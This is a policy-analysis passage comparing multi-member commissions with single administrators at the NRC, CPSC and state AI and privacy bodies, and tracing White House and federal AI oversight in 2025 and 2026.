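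In Acharya (2026), *'Independence does not mean isolation'*, Nieh defends the NRC's autonomy and argues that the country's need for power requires faster licensing. The executive order, however, directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. Congress created the agency in 1974 to separate regulating nuclear power from promoting it. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) points to another limit, the NRC's capacity to complete reviews on time. In September a House committee unanimously approved six bills on matters including staffing, hearings and independent technical review.

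### The case for one administrator at the CPSC

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972 to protect people from dangerous consumer products. In 1987 GAO suggested replacing its commissioners with a single administrator. In support, Frazier (1987), in *Administrative Structure of the Consumer Product Safety Commission*, told a Senate subcommittee that the agency had had nine chairs in 14 years, four of them acting, and that nine of its 13 former commissioners had left before their terms ended. Over the previous five years, commissioners had voted unanimously 73% of the time, and the chair had been on the winning side 95% of the time. The other four commissioners and their staffs cost about $1.1 million a year, or 3% of the budget.

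All the former confirmed chairs favored a single administrator. Critics of the commission said that its decisions were slow, that members often did not understand the technical issues, and that they meddled in daily operations. Three of the five commissioners then in office disagreed, arguing that the agency needed several members to stay independent and to hear different views.

GAO conceded that it had found no objective way to compare the two structures, and its evidence is weaker than it looks. Even if the chair changed every year and a half, a single administrator appointed by the same presidents might have changed as often, and the other commissioners' terms would at least have overlapped. GAO acknowledged that unanimous votes may mean members had already settled their differences in discussion. The witnesses also had interests of their own, because former chairs had felt the limits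 on their power and sitting commissioners would have lost their jobs under a single administrator.

Congress kept the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), but two seats that fell vacant in 1986 stayed empty. According to Product Safety Letter, the CPSC ran with at most three members for a quarter century.

### Losing the quorum

The CPSC normally needs three members for a quorum. When only three are in office, two of them can act with no time limit. When only two are left, they can act for six months and then lose their power to vote. One resignation from a three-member commission therefore starts the six-month limit. In 2005, that limit expired before the Senate had confirmed a new commissioner.

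Hal Stratton, the chairman, resigned in July 2006, and the quorum expired the following January. Congress restored it temporarily in August 2007, but HeraldNet's *Consumer safety panel hamstrung by vacancy* (2008) reported that it lapsed again six months later. The agency regained its voting power when another law took effect in August 2008. It lacked a quorum for about 13 of the 19 months between January 2007 and August 2008.

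Thomas Moore, one of the two remaining commissioners, wrote in *On the temporary restoration of the quorum* (2007) that during the first lapse the agency could not advance new rules, accept negotiated penalties, issue subpoenas, sign agreements with foreign governments or change its approved budget. Its position in talks over voluntary recalls had also weakened, presumably because companies knew it could not order one. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Lack of quorum at the CPSC*, the agency could only issue a news release when it found that a children's all-terrain vehicle, the Kazuma Meerkat 50, had failing brakes.

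The staff kept investigating accidents, warning the public and negotiating recalls, including one in June 2007 of about 1.5 million toy trains with lead paint. Before the quorum expired, the commissioners had delegated some powers in CPSC's *Interim Delegation of Authority in the Absence of a Quorum* (2007). The general counsel could publish rules the commission had already approved, and a senior compliance official could settle violations for up to $50,000. Either commissioner could block such a settlement by objecting within five business days.

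### The dismissals of 2025

On May 9, 2025, Trump fired the CPSC's three Democrats, Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric and Richard Trumka. They had resisted staff cuts and voted to keep representatives of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, out of the agency's headquarters, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026).

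A commission's policy can swing quickly when its membership changes all at once, as it did over the next few weeks. On May 13 the two remaining Republicans withdrew a proposed safety standard for lithium-ion batteries. A federal judge reinstated the Democrats in June, and on June 17 they reversed the withdrawal, as the National Law Review reported. In July the Supreme Court let Trump remove them again while the case continued. An appeals court upheld the firings in September 2026, after *Slaughter*, and the judge closed the case on November 30.

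Douglas Dziak, one of the two Republicans on the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), left on August 22, 2025. That day he and the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, voted to delegate nearly all the commission's powers to the chairman. *CPSC* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, concluded that the commission had in effect become a single-administrator agency. Feldman was its only commissioner for almost a year. The CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) announced that it had regained a quorum on September 8, 2026.

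| Work | First lapse, January to August 2007 | Latest lapse, August 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New safety rules | Stopped, except rules the commission had already approved | Acting chairman could issue them |
| Mandatory recalls | Stopped | Acting chairman could file the complaint and decide the appeal |
| Civil penalties | Mostly stopped, apart from a few pending cases and small settlements | Acting chairman could set and settle them |
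| Subpoenas | Stopped | Certain subpoenas stopped |
| Investigations, warnings and voluntary recalls | Continued, with less bargaining power | Continued |

Both delegations rested on the same law, which lets the commission delegate any power except certain subpoenas to its officers and employees. The commissioners of 2007 read it cautiously, and Moore doubted that it even let them delegate the hiring and firing of senior staff. The commissioners of 2025 read it so broadly that the agency could continue nearly all its work after losing its quorum. But one man could now accuse a company and then judge its appeal, a combination the Brownlow Committee thought unfair even when several commissioners shared those powers. A company that loses such a case may well ask a court whether Congress meant to allow this.

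It is hard to say how the agency performed under one person. Its executive director, Brien Lorenze, reported in August 2025 that recalls and unilateral warnings were up 28% on the same months of 2024, but Feldman had colleagues for nearly all of that period. The agency often issues unilateral warnings because a company has refused a recall, so the rise could also partly reflect less cooperation. In October 2026 the CPSC publicized a report in which its inspector general credited Feldman's leadership with progress on old management problems. But former employees said in Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026) that they feared cuts had left the agency weaker than ever.

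The restored commission may not give Feldman much independent advice, because one of its two new members, Lorenze, had been running the staff under him.

### Two commissions that could only advise

Congress set up two temporary commissions in a 2018 defense law, one on cyberattacks and one on AI. They show what a commission can achieve by persuasion alone.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission issued 82 recommendations in March 2020. Four of its 14 members, including both chairmen, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, were sitting legislators who could put its proposals into bills themselves. One proposal became the law creating the national cyber director. A successor project at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, has tracked the recommendations. It counted 30.5% as fully implemented in 2022, according to Edwards in *Cyberspace Solarium Commission Report*,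 and 48% in 2024.

The number then fell. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) put full implementation at 35%, with another 34% close to it and 17% on track. These shares imply a drop from about 39 completed recommendations to 29. Nearly a quarter of the completed ones lost that status, the first such reversal since 2020, according to HSToday's *U.S. Cybersecurity Progress Stalls* (2025). The project's list of urgent repairs suggests that lost funding and the loss of a council may have contributed. The list includes restoring money to the State Department and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, and bringing back the council, through which companies and officials had shared information.

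The people who do the scoring support the recommendations, so they have some reason to count generously, which makes the decline more believable. Like the cyber office's milestones, though, the score does not show whether attacks fell. The commission's work was also easier to undo than a license requirement, because an administration can cut an office's staff without repealing the law that created it, and the commission no longer had any power to object.

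The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence worked from 2018 to 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the 15-member body. It published 27 preliminary judgments in November 2019 and then decided not to hold its advice until the final report, due in March 2021. In its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the commission explained that waiting would not serve the country when AI was moving so fast and Congress was already writing the next budget. The document includes a funding table and draft legislation so that congressional staff could use it immediately.

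Congress acted quickly on some of the commission's recommendations. The commission proposed a task force to plan a national AI research resource, which would give university researchers access to computing power and data. Ten months later, on January 1, 2021, a law creating the task force took effect, and a pilot program opened in 2024. The commission also wanted the Pentagon's AI center to report directly to the defense secretary, and the same law moved it up to report to the deputy secretary.

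Nobody seems to have kept a public scorecard for the AI commission like the one for the cyber commission, so there is no reliable figure for the share of its recommendations that became law. The previous paragraph picks out the successes, which may make the record look better than a full count would.

The content of the advice matters as much as the adoption rate. The unclassified recommendations of March 2020 covered research money, hiring, microchips, allies, the Pentagon's organization and ethics training for officials. They would have doubled federal spending on non-defense AI research to $2 billion, but none would have required a private developer to do anything. The members included the heads of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business, along with senior people from Microsoft and Google. They knew the technology well, but their companies stood to gain from more federal spending on AI.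 The commission's mandate, national security and competition, may explain the lack of requirements for developers better than its membership does, but a body with these members was unlikely to propose a strict regulator.

### What several members add

An agency doesn't have to be a commission to issue licenses or conduct inspections. Of eight other health and safety regulators that GAO looked at in 1987, seven had a single head, including the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) have the same number of seats but very different powers. A reactor's owner needs the NRC's permission to start it, while the maker of the Meerkat could sell it until the CPSC took action.

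Staff numbers also affect how a commission performs, and GAO's case against the CPSC's structure covered years of deep staff cuts. The agency's full-time staff fell from 814 in April 1981 to 502 in August 1987, and its regional offices lost more than half their people, according to GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission*. A single administrator would have had the same shortage. The commissioners chose the option their staff recommended nearly 90% of the time, so on most questions the staff's knowledge probably mattered more than the number of people voting.

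Having several commissioners made a difference when someone inside the agency needed another person to turn to. The worried inspector could take his case to two commissioners after his managers had ignored him, and Jaczko's colleagues could complain about him as equals. Such episodes are rare and hard to count, and the inspector reached the commissioners too late for it to help. The main drawbacks of having several members were confusion about who was in charge, which the 1980 plan reduced at the NRC, and the risk of losing a quorum.

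Empty seats seem to get filled sooner when an industry needs licenses. By the autumn of 2025 the NRC was down to three members, the minimum it needs to act. Losing one more would have stopped it from issuing licenses that both the president and the industry wanted, and the Senate confirmed Nieh that December. The CPSC does not license products, and Trump did not nominate anyone to restore its quorum until February 2026, nine months after he fired its three Democrats.

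## The states as a comparison

The NRC and the CPSC regulate such different things that comparing them reveals little about the effect of having several members. The states look like a better test because all fifty regulate many of the same industries, and they use both commissions and single officials.

State constitutions also leave more room for independent commissions. *Trump v. Slaughter* does not bind the states, because it interprets the article of the federal Constitution that creates the presidency. State law determines whether a governor can fire a commissioner. Ballotpedia's *Executive control of agencies* (2020) found 26 state constitutions that let governors remove agency officials, 14 at will and 12 only for cause.

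Governors also share power with officials they did not choose. Voters in 43 states elect the attorney general, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. *Understanding State Agency Independence* (Seifter 2018) describes governors competing with such officials for control of policy, and legislatures trying to change how much influence governors have over commissions. A state commission may lose its independence in these fights, but no state ruling could end removal protection in every state at once, as *Slaughter* probably did for dozens of federal commissions.

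### Utilities and insurance

Every state has a public utility commission, usually with three or five members, and nearly all of these commissions set the rates that private electricity companies charge. Nearly every state has a single commissioner to regulate insurance. Voters elect the utility commissioners in about ten states and the insurance commissioner in 11. Elsewhere the governor usually appoints them.

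States seem to choose between a commission and a single commissioner according to the work. In a rate case, a company asks to charge more, customers' representatives object, and the commissioners hear evidence from both before they vote, much like a panel of judges. An insurance commissioner licenses companies, checks that they can pay their claims, and may have to take over a failing insurer within days. If insurance regulators act faster than utility regulators, the reason may be the industry rather than the number of people in charge.

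Comparing states within one field avoids that problem, but nearly all states chose the same design. They do differ in whether regulators are elected or appointed. In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate compared utility regulation across states over time and found that elected regulators favored consumers more than appointed ones did. They reasoned that regulation is the only issue in an election for regulators, while people choosing a governor have many issues in mind and seldom think about electricity rates, so a governor can appoint someone the companies like without losing many votes.

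That finding counts against the Brownlow Committee's belief that regulators answer to voters best through a single chief executive, but not decisively, because states that elect their regulators may also differ from the others in other ways, and few states ever switch. Lower rates also don't always mean better regulation, since a company that earns too little may neglect its power lines. And the study compares ways of choosing regulators, so it doesn't show whether one regulator does better than five.

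States that have changed how many people make the decisions are the most useful cases, but other things usually changed too. In 1993 Texas replaced a three-member insurance board with a single commissioner, two years after its legislature rewrote the system for regulating insurance rates. Any later change in premiums could have come from either reform. Oregon replaced its single utility commissioner with a commission of three in the 1980s. In January 2023 New Mexico replaced five elected utility commissioners with three appointed ones, so the commission's size and selection method changed together.

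Virginia comes closest to using the same design for utilities and insurance, because its three-member State Corporation Commission oversees both. But the commission appoints an insurance commissioner to run the daily work. President Carter's 1980 plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission divided responsibilities in a similar way.

### California's privacy board

Of all the states, California comes closest to having a standing commission for new technology. On November 3, 2020, more than 9.3 million voters approved Proposition 24, which strengthened the state's privacy law and created the California Privacy Protection Agency, now nicknamed CalPrivacy. Its five-member board hires the staff, makes rules and decides the cases that the agency's enforcement division brings. The attorney general can still sue companies under the same law, according to the California Attorney General's *California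 Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments*.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's board members have less protection from dismissal than FTC commissioners had before 2026. Under the agency's *Board Handbook*, each member serves at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, for no more than eight consecutive years. The main safeguard is that four different authorities appoint the members. The governor picks the chair and one other member, while the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of the Assembly pick one each. A governor who wanted a new majority could therefore replace only two of the five. Under *Buckley v. Valeo*, Congress could not copy this arrangement.

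The handbook also has rules against capture. For a year after leaving, members may not work for a company that faced an enforcement action during their time on the board or in the five years before it. For two years, they may not be paid to represent anyone before the agency.

Proposition 24 required the agency to write rules on automated decisions, and the rules took almost five years. The staff published a first draft on November 27, 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Administrative Law adopted regulations under California Consumer Privacy Act*. The board adopted the final version on July 24, 2025, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved it that September. The drafting, hearings and votes took 22 months. Most of the delay came in the three years before that, a period that included OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. The agency was then hiring its first staff and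 preparing other rules, so the time it took to set up the agency probably mattered more than disagreement among its members.

California's privacy rules let consumers opt out when a business uses automated technology to make significant decisions about them, such as those on jobs, housing, education or health care. Businesses must comply by January 1, 2027. The rules also require some companies to assess privacy risks and undergo cybersecurity audits, with the first filings due in April 2028, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

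The board weakened the rules considerably before adopting them. Early drafts would have covered any decision that involved a person's location or biometric data, according to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that wanted the broader version. One board member, Alastair Mactaggart, argued that the drafts went beyond the statute and burdened businesses too much. His view carried weight because he was the main backer of Proposition 24. Industry groups also objected, as did the governor in a letter. Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025) reported that the final vote was unanimous, and both industry groups and consumer advocates complained about the result.

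A single administrator might have given way to the same pressure, and with less public argument. Whether the board was right to give way depends partly on the costs. The projected cost to businesses fell from $10 billion over ten years to $4.8 billion, according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*. The agency put the benefits at $282 billion, but most of that is an expected fall in crime from the audits and risk assessments, so the estimate is poor evidence about the rules for automated decisions.

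### The agency's money, staff and fines

CalPrivacy had just over 40 employees and a $12.8 million budget in 2024, and 54 positions and $15.8 million in 2025, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Annual Report 2025*. *Administrative & Budget Update* (Chitambira, 2026) lists a budget of $19.7 million and nine new positions for the year that began in July 2026. Only $204,000 of that year's $3.1 million increase came from the state's general fund. Most of the rest came from a fund for registering data brokers, which sell information about people they do not deal with directly and pay the agency a yearly fee.

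Proposition 24 also guarantees the agency $10 million a year from the general fund, adjusted for the cost of living, so legislators who dislike its decisions cannot easily deprive it of money. The CPSC had no such guarantee when its staff shrank in the 1980s.

The agency gained its enforcement powers in 2023 and announced its first fine against a major company, Honda, in March 2025. By mid-November 2026, its fines against eight companies totaled about $8.3 million, with $2.3 million from three cases in 2025 and $6 million from five in 2026. These figures exclude a fine against Ford and most penalties on data brokers. The largest fines were $2.975 million from FedEx and $1.55 million from Hertz, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). The agency had also brought 17 actions against data brokers and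 worked with the attorney general and district attorneys on a $12.75 million settlement with General Motors.

These fines are small for companies of this size. FedEx takes in more than $2.975 million every half hour. The orders that come with the fines may matter more. Hertz has to test its opt-out tools every quarter, and the clothing retailer Filson must stop sharing data from customers' devices with advertising companies until it can certify that it complies with the order.

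Records show that some of these orders came from the agency's own work. The case against Tractor Supply, a chain of rural stores, began with a consumer's complaint, one of more than 10,000 that the agency has received since 2023. The company had to pay a $1.35 million fine and change its practices. But these figures measure the agency's activity, not how many companies now honor customers' choices. They also don't reflect the rules on automated decisions, which companies do not yet have to follow.

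The board has been stable so far. All five seats were filled in November 2026, and Jennifer Urban, the first chair, was still in the post. The staff has changed more. Michael Macko ran enforcement in April 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Leader's Goal* (2026) reported on his plans, but an acting deputy director had replaced him by November. The agency still issued the FedEx and Hertz decisions that month without a permanent enforcement chief.

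### Utah's office for AI policy

Utah created a much smaller body, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in May 2024. It is part of the state's Department of Commerce, whose executive director appoints the office's director, according to Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 13-72-201* (2026). The director is Zach Boyd, a mathematician on leave from Brigham Young University.

The main tool of Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is an agreement that relaxes an existing rule for one AI product for a limited time, under supervision. The head of the agency that regulates the industry must also agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The agreements can require the company to compensate users who are harmed, or to pay civil fines.

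The office made its first two agreements in 2024 and 2025, according to the National Law Review. One was with ElizaChat, whose mental health app schools can offer to teenagers, and the other was with Dentacor, whose product helps diagnose dental conditions. The next, with Doctronic, covers prescription refills. KSL's *The trust factor* describes it as the first state-approved program in which AI takes part in medical decisions about renewing prescriptions.

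This method solves part of the coordinator's usual problem, which is that asking a busy agency to study a new technology only gives it more work. Utah's office brings the agency a company that is willing to supply evidence in return for relief from a rule, so both have a reason to take part. But the office learns only about companies that volunteer, and a careless company has little reason to invite supervision.

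Utah's AI policy office must report every year to a legislative committee on its agreements and propose laws based on what it has learned. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) changed the office's duties but gave it no money. Even a good record of agreements would not show that the office could handle a dangerous product, because it has no power to take one off the market.

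### New York's frontier AI office

New York gave its office powers over the largest AI developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final amendments on March 27, 2026. The law covers frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The act puts the new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which has a single head and already regulates the state's banks and insurers. The department can write rules and enforce parts of the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers must report certain safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison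 Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

The 72-hour reports would give the office information that neither a White House coordinator nor Utah's office can demand. Housing the office in an established department may also save it some of the years CalPrivacy spent building an organization. But the department's experience is with banks and insurers, so the office will need to hire people who understand AI models. As of December 2026, a month before the law takes effect, the state does not seem to have announced a director, staff or budget for the office.

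California made a similar choice for frontier AI. Under its 2025 law on these models, developers report incidents to the governor's emergency services office, and the attorney general enforces the law. The state already had an expert privacy board with its own technologists, but the legislature did not give it this work.

### Chief AI officers

Some states have named a chief AI officer, who typically coordinates how the state's own agencies use AI and has no authority over private developers. These posts are too new to have much of a record, but states have had chief privacy officers and chief data officers for longer, and their experience suggests what to expect.

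Thirty-one states have a chief privacy officer or an equivalent, and many of these officers help govern AI, according to Route Fifty's *State privacy officers persist despite limited resources, report finds* (2026). They commonly complain of too little money, too few staff and an ill-defined role. NASCIO, the association of state technology chiefs, found in *The 2026 State Chief Privacy Officer Survey* (2026) that 43% of the officers surveyed had privacy staff reporting to them, up from 35% in 2024, with a median of three.

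State chief data officers reported budgets from $325,000 to $25 million in the Beeck Center's *The 2025 State Chief Data Officer Survey* (2025), and six reported having none. One wrote of having to "find a lot of my own money", and another spent most of their time arguing for funds. Smart Cities Dive reported that only 25% of state chief information officers had dedicated funding for AI. An AI coordinator without a budget has to persuade agencies to pay for the work themselves, as the federal AIDS coordinators did.

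Turnover among state coordinators may be lower than in the White House. States changed their chief information officers 12 times in 2024 and 11 times in 2025, according to NASCIO (2026). At that rate the average officer would stay between four and five years, compared with about two for White House coordinators. But few states elected governors in those two years, while 36 did in November 2026. New governors often appoint their own officers, so the average stay over a full election cycle is probably shorter.

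### The Texas council

Texas chose an advisory commission. The state's 2025 AI law created an Artificial Intelligence Council of seven members, who serve staggered four-year terms. The governor appoints three, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two each, according to the Texas Legislature. California splits its appointments in much the same way, but the Texas council has no binding power. The summary in AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025) misleadingly describes the council as a body that regulates AI, though the statute forbids it to issue binding rules. The attorney general enforces the act.

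The council's section of the law took effect on January 1, 2026, but nobody seems to have announced any appointments by December. The council is easy to confuse with a board that advises on AI in state agencies, to which Governor Greg Abbott named eight people in November 2025 (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board*, 2025). Three officials must each act to fill the council, whereas Abbott could fill the board alone. This may explain part of the difference, and it is the drawback of dividing appointments as California does.

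| Body | Design | Main powers | Money | Staff and leaders | Results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Privacy Protection Agency | Five-member board | Rules, investigations, fines and orders | $19.7 million in 2026–27, with a guaranteed minimum | About 60 positions; same chair since the start; acting enforcement head | About $8.3 million in fines on eight companies; automated-decision rules not yet binding on businesses |
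| Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Single office in the commerce department | Temporary relief from rules, with another agency's consent | No new money in its 2026 bill | Small team under one director | Agreements with ElizaChat, Dentacor and Doctronic |
| New York's frontier AI office | Single office in the financial regulator | Rules, incident reports and enforcement from January 2027 | No announced budget | No announced director | None yet |
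| State chief AI officers | Coordinators | Guidance on agencies' own use of AI | Often no dedicated AI funding | Probably few staff, like privacy officers | Little record so far |
| Texas Artificial Intelligence Council | Seven-member advisory body | Advice only | No separate budget announced | No announced members | None yet |

The comparison has the same problem as the one between utilities and insurance. California's board handles privacy, while New York's office will deal with accidents and risks from a few very large developers. CalPrivacy has by far the strongest record, but it started three and a half years before Utah's office and has steadier funding. The table does show that binding powers take years to have an effect after a legislature or the voters grant them.

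### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations, which would have covered CalPrivacy's automated-decision rules. The agency wrote to the House in opposition, then organized a letter to the Senate with other states' regulators. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. A permanent agency can lobby in its own defense, which an unfilled council cannot, but the margin was so large that the ban would probably have failed without CalPrivacy's opposition.

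The administration then tried other means, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's 2024 AI act where the two conflict.

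The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws. The group is right that an executive order cannot do so by itself. The FTC's theory is harder to dismiss, because courts do strike down state laws that conflict with federal ones, even when Congress never mentioned the states. No court has yet ruled on whether the FTC's general authority over deceptive business practices conflicts with a particular state AI law.

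Lawsuits may lead states to narrow their laws even without a ruling. Colorado faced suits from the Justice Department and from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and in May 2026 it replaced its AI act with a narrower law based on notices to consumers. Colorado's legislators had already delayed the act because of their own doubts, so the lawsuits may be only part of the reason for the change.

A statute would settle more. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave alone general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors and state governments' own purchases.

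New York's office would lose the most under that wording, since incident reports are central to its work. It might argue that a law signed in 2025 is not a new obligation, but rules it writes later would be harder to defend. The RAISE Act could partly avoid this problem because it lets the office accept federal standards in place of its own for incident reports, according to Davis Polk. California's automated-decision rules apply to businesses that use the technology, so the exceptions would probably protect those rules. Utah's agreements relax rules instead of adding any, and neither the Texas council nor a chief AI officer orders developers to do anything.

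On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law stands if it protects people more than the federal one and gives way if it protects them less. This change would help New York. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days, New York's 72-hour deadline would survive under a floor, but not under a rule that set the same deadline everywhere. Some state laws are stricter in one respect and looser in another, so somebody would have to decide which count as more protective. A House with a Democratic majority will take up the question in January 2027, just as the New York law takes effect, so the new office may have to write its first rules without knowing whether they will last.

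## Federal oversight of AI in 2025 and 2026

Congress may override New York's AI office before the federal government has a similar one. In 2025 and 2026, the federal government dealt with AI developers mainly through the White House, where the person coordinating the agencies kept changing. In the autumn of 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its own legal powers against some of the same companies, so the two methods can be roughly compared.

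### David Sacks, part-time adviser

Before returning to office, President Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Trump soon signed an order telling officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The order also gave Sacks and two other advisers 180 days to write an action plan, which the White House published in July 2025, almost exactly on time. The task suited a coordinator because it had a deadline and did not require any agency to give up money or authority.

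Sacks was a special government employee, so he could work only about two and a half days a week. According to Curi's *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (2026), the law also bars such employees from matters in which they have a financial interest, and Sacks took steps to divest from some companies. He left the post in March 2026, after about 14 months.

Sacks remained influential after leaving his White House job. He became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and kept talking to Trump. That spring he also reportedly stepped in to delay an early version of an AI security order, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in federal offices. An adviser who can hold up an order after leaving the White House plainly has the president's trust, but it is hard for Congress or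 the agencies to know whether he is acting for the president or giving a private opinion.

### Susie Wiles and the June 2026 order

Nobody held the title of AI czar for the next six months, but Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, did the job. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* called her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the eight months before she left, and said she routed the work of the departments and agencies.

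Unlike most coordinators, a chief of staff can be certain that the president will back her. An agency head who refused Wiles had little reason to think Trump would take the agency's side. But Wiles was also running the rest of the White House in an election year, and her authority over AI would end when she left the job.

Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, made AI security urgent when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced it in April 2026. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives about security before the model's release, and Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement. Wiles joined the White House meetings with Anthropic and reportedly pushed for a voluntary arrangement with developers, according to Horizon.

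Trump's executive order of June 2 followed that approach. It works in three steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The NSA's director uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers can share those models with the government before releasing them.

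The third step is voluntary, so a developer that prefers not to share a model breaks no rule.

The order also gave large jobs to agencies with few people to do them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The national cyber director's office, which reportedly led the drafting, had a few dozen employees and was losing some who worked on AI. The Treasury had done very little on AI policy six months earlier. As a coordinator, Wiles could assign work to all three but could not supply the engineers to do it.

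A national security memorandum followed on June 6. One expert in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argued that codifying a policy makes it a credible commitment. That is true of a statute, but a president can replace a memorandum as easily as Trump discarded his predecessor's AI policies in 2025. Congress had already made one commitment by statute in Section 1535 of the defense act for fiscal 2026, which set up a steering committee on the future of AI under the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee's job is to plan the Pentagon's own use of AI, so it does not oversee developers.

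The strongest federal action that month came from the Commerce Department, which had statutory authority to act. Within weeks of the order, it used export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model, Horizon reported. Export controls had mostly covered chips and the machines that make them. The White House may well have made the decision, but the Commerce Department had the power to enforce it, and neither Wiles nor any other adviser could have issued the restriction.

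### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department also has the government's main civilian office for testing AI models. It opened the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Under voluntary agreements with the leading developers, the center tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It has also evaluated Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4.

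The center's leaders have not stayed long. The first director left in February 2025, after about a year. Chris Fall resigned as head in July 2026 after three months and gave no reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). Even White House coordinators typically stay roughly two years. The center's technical staff may have carried on much as before, since they can run tests without a permanent head. But a head who leaves after three months has little time to negotiate new agreements with developers or defend the office's budget.

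The center's role shrank too. The 2025 action plan recommended that the center evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. Eleven months later, the June order gave its parent agency only a consulting role in the classified test and the voluntary sharing arrangement. OpenAI and others in the industry argued publicly for keeping evaluations in a civilian agency.

There is a reasonable case for giving the work to either the NSA or the civilian center. The NSA has far more people who understand hacking. The civilian center can publish more of what it finds, which matters to Congress and to companies that use the models, and developers with foreign customers have a commercial reason to keep an intelligence agency at a distance. Congress had not decided who should do the work, so the White House could move it with one order and later move it back.

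### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced on September 19, 2026 that he would create an "AI Force" and name a new czar. According to Curi, the announcement surprised his advisers and was an attempt to turn the debate from safety to economic growth. People quickly began competing for the job, but financial conflicts counted against outsiders. Anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic might have had to sell shares just before the companies went public.

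Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, saw the plan mainly as a response to the industry's bad publicity and doubted that a new adviser would change much. Her view fits a pattern in which presidents name coordinators when the public is angry and there is no time to reorganize anything.

On September 29, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that tells agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He also announced an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise working with the companies over regulating them.

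The accord is one page long and includes no penalties or timeline. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but declined to sign (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Trump has called it "morally binding".

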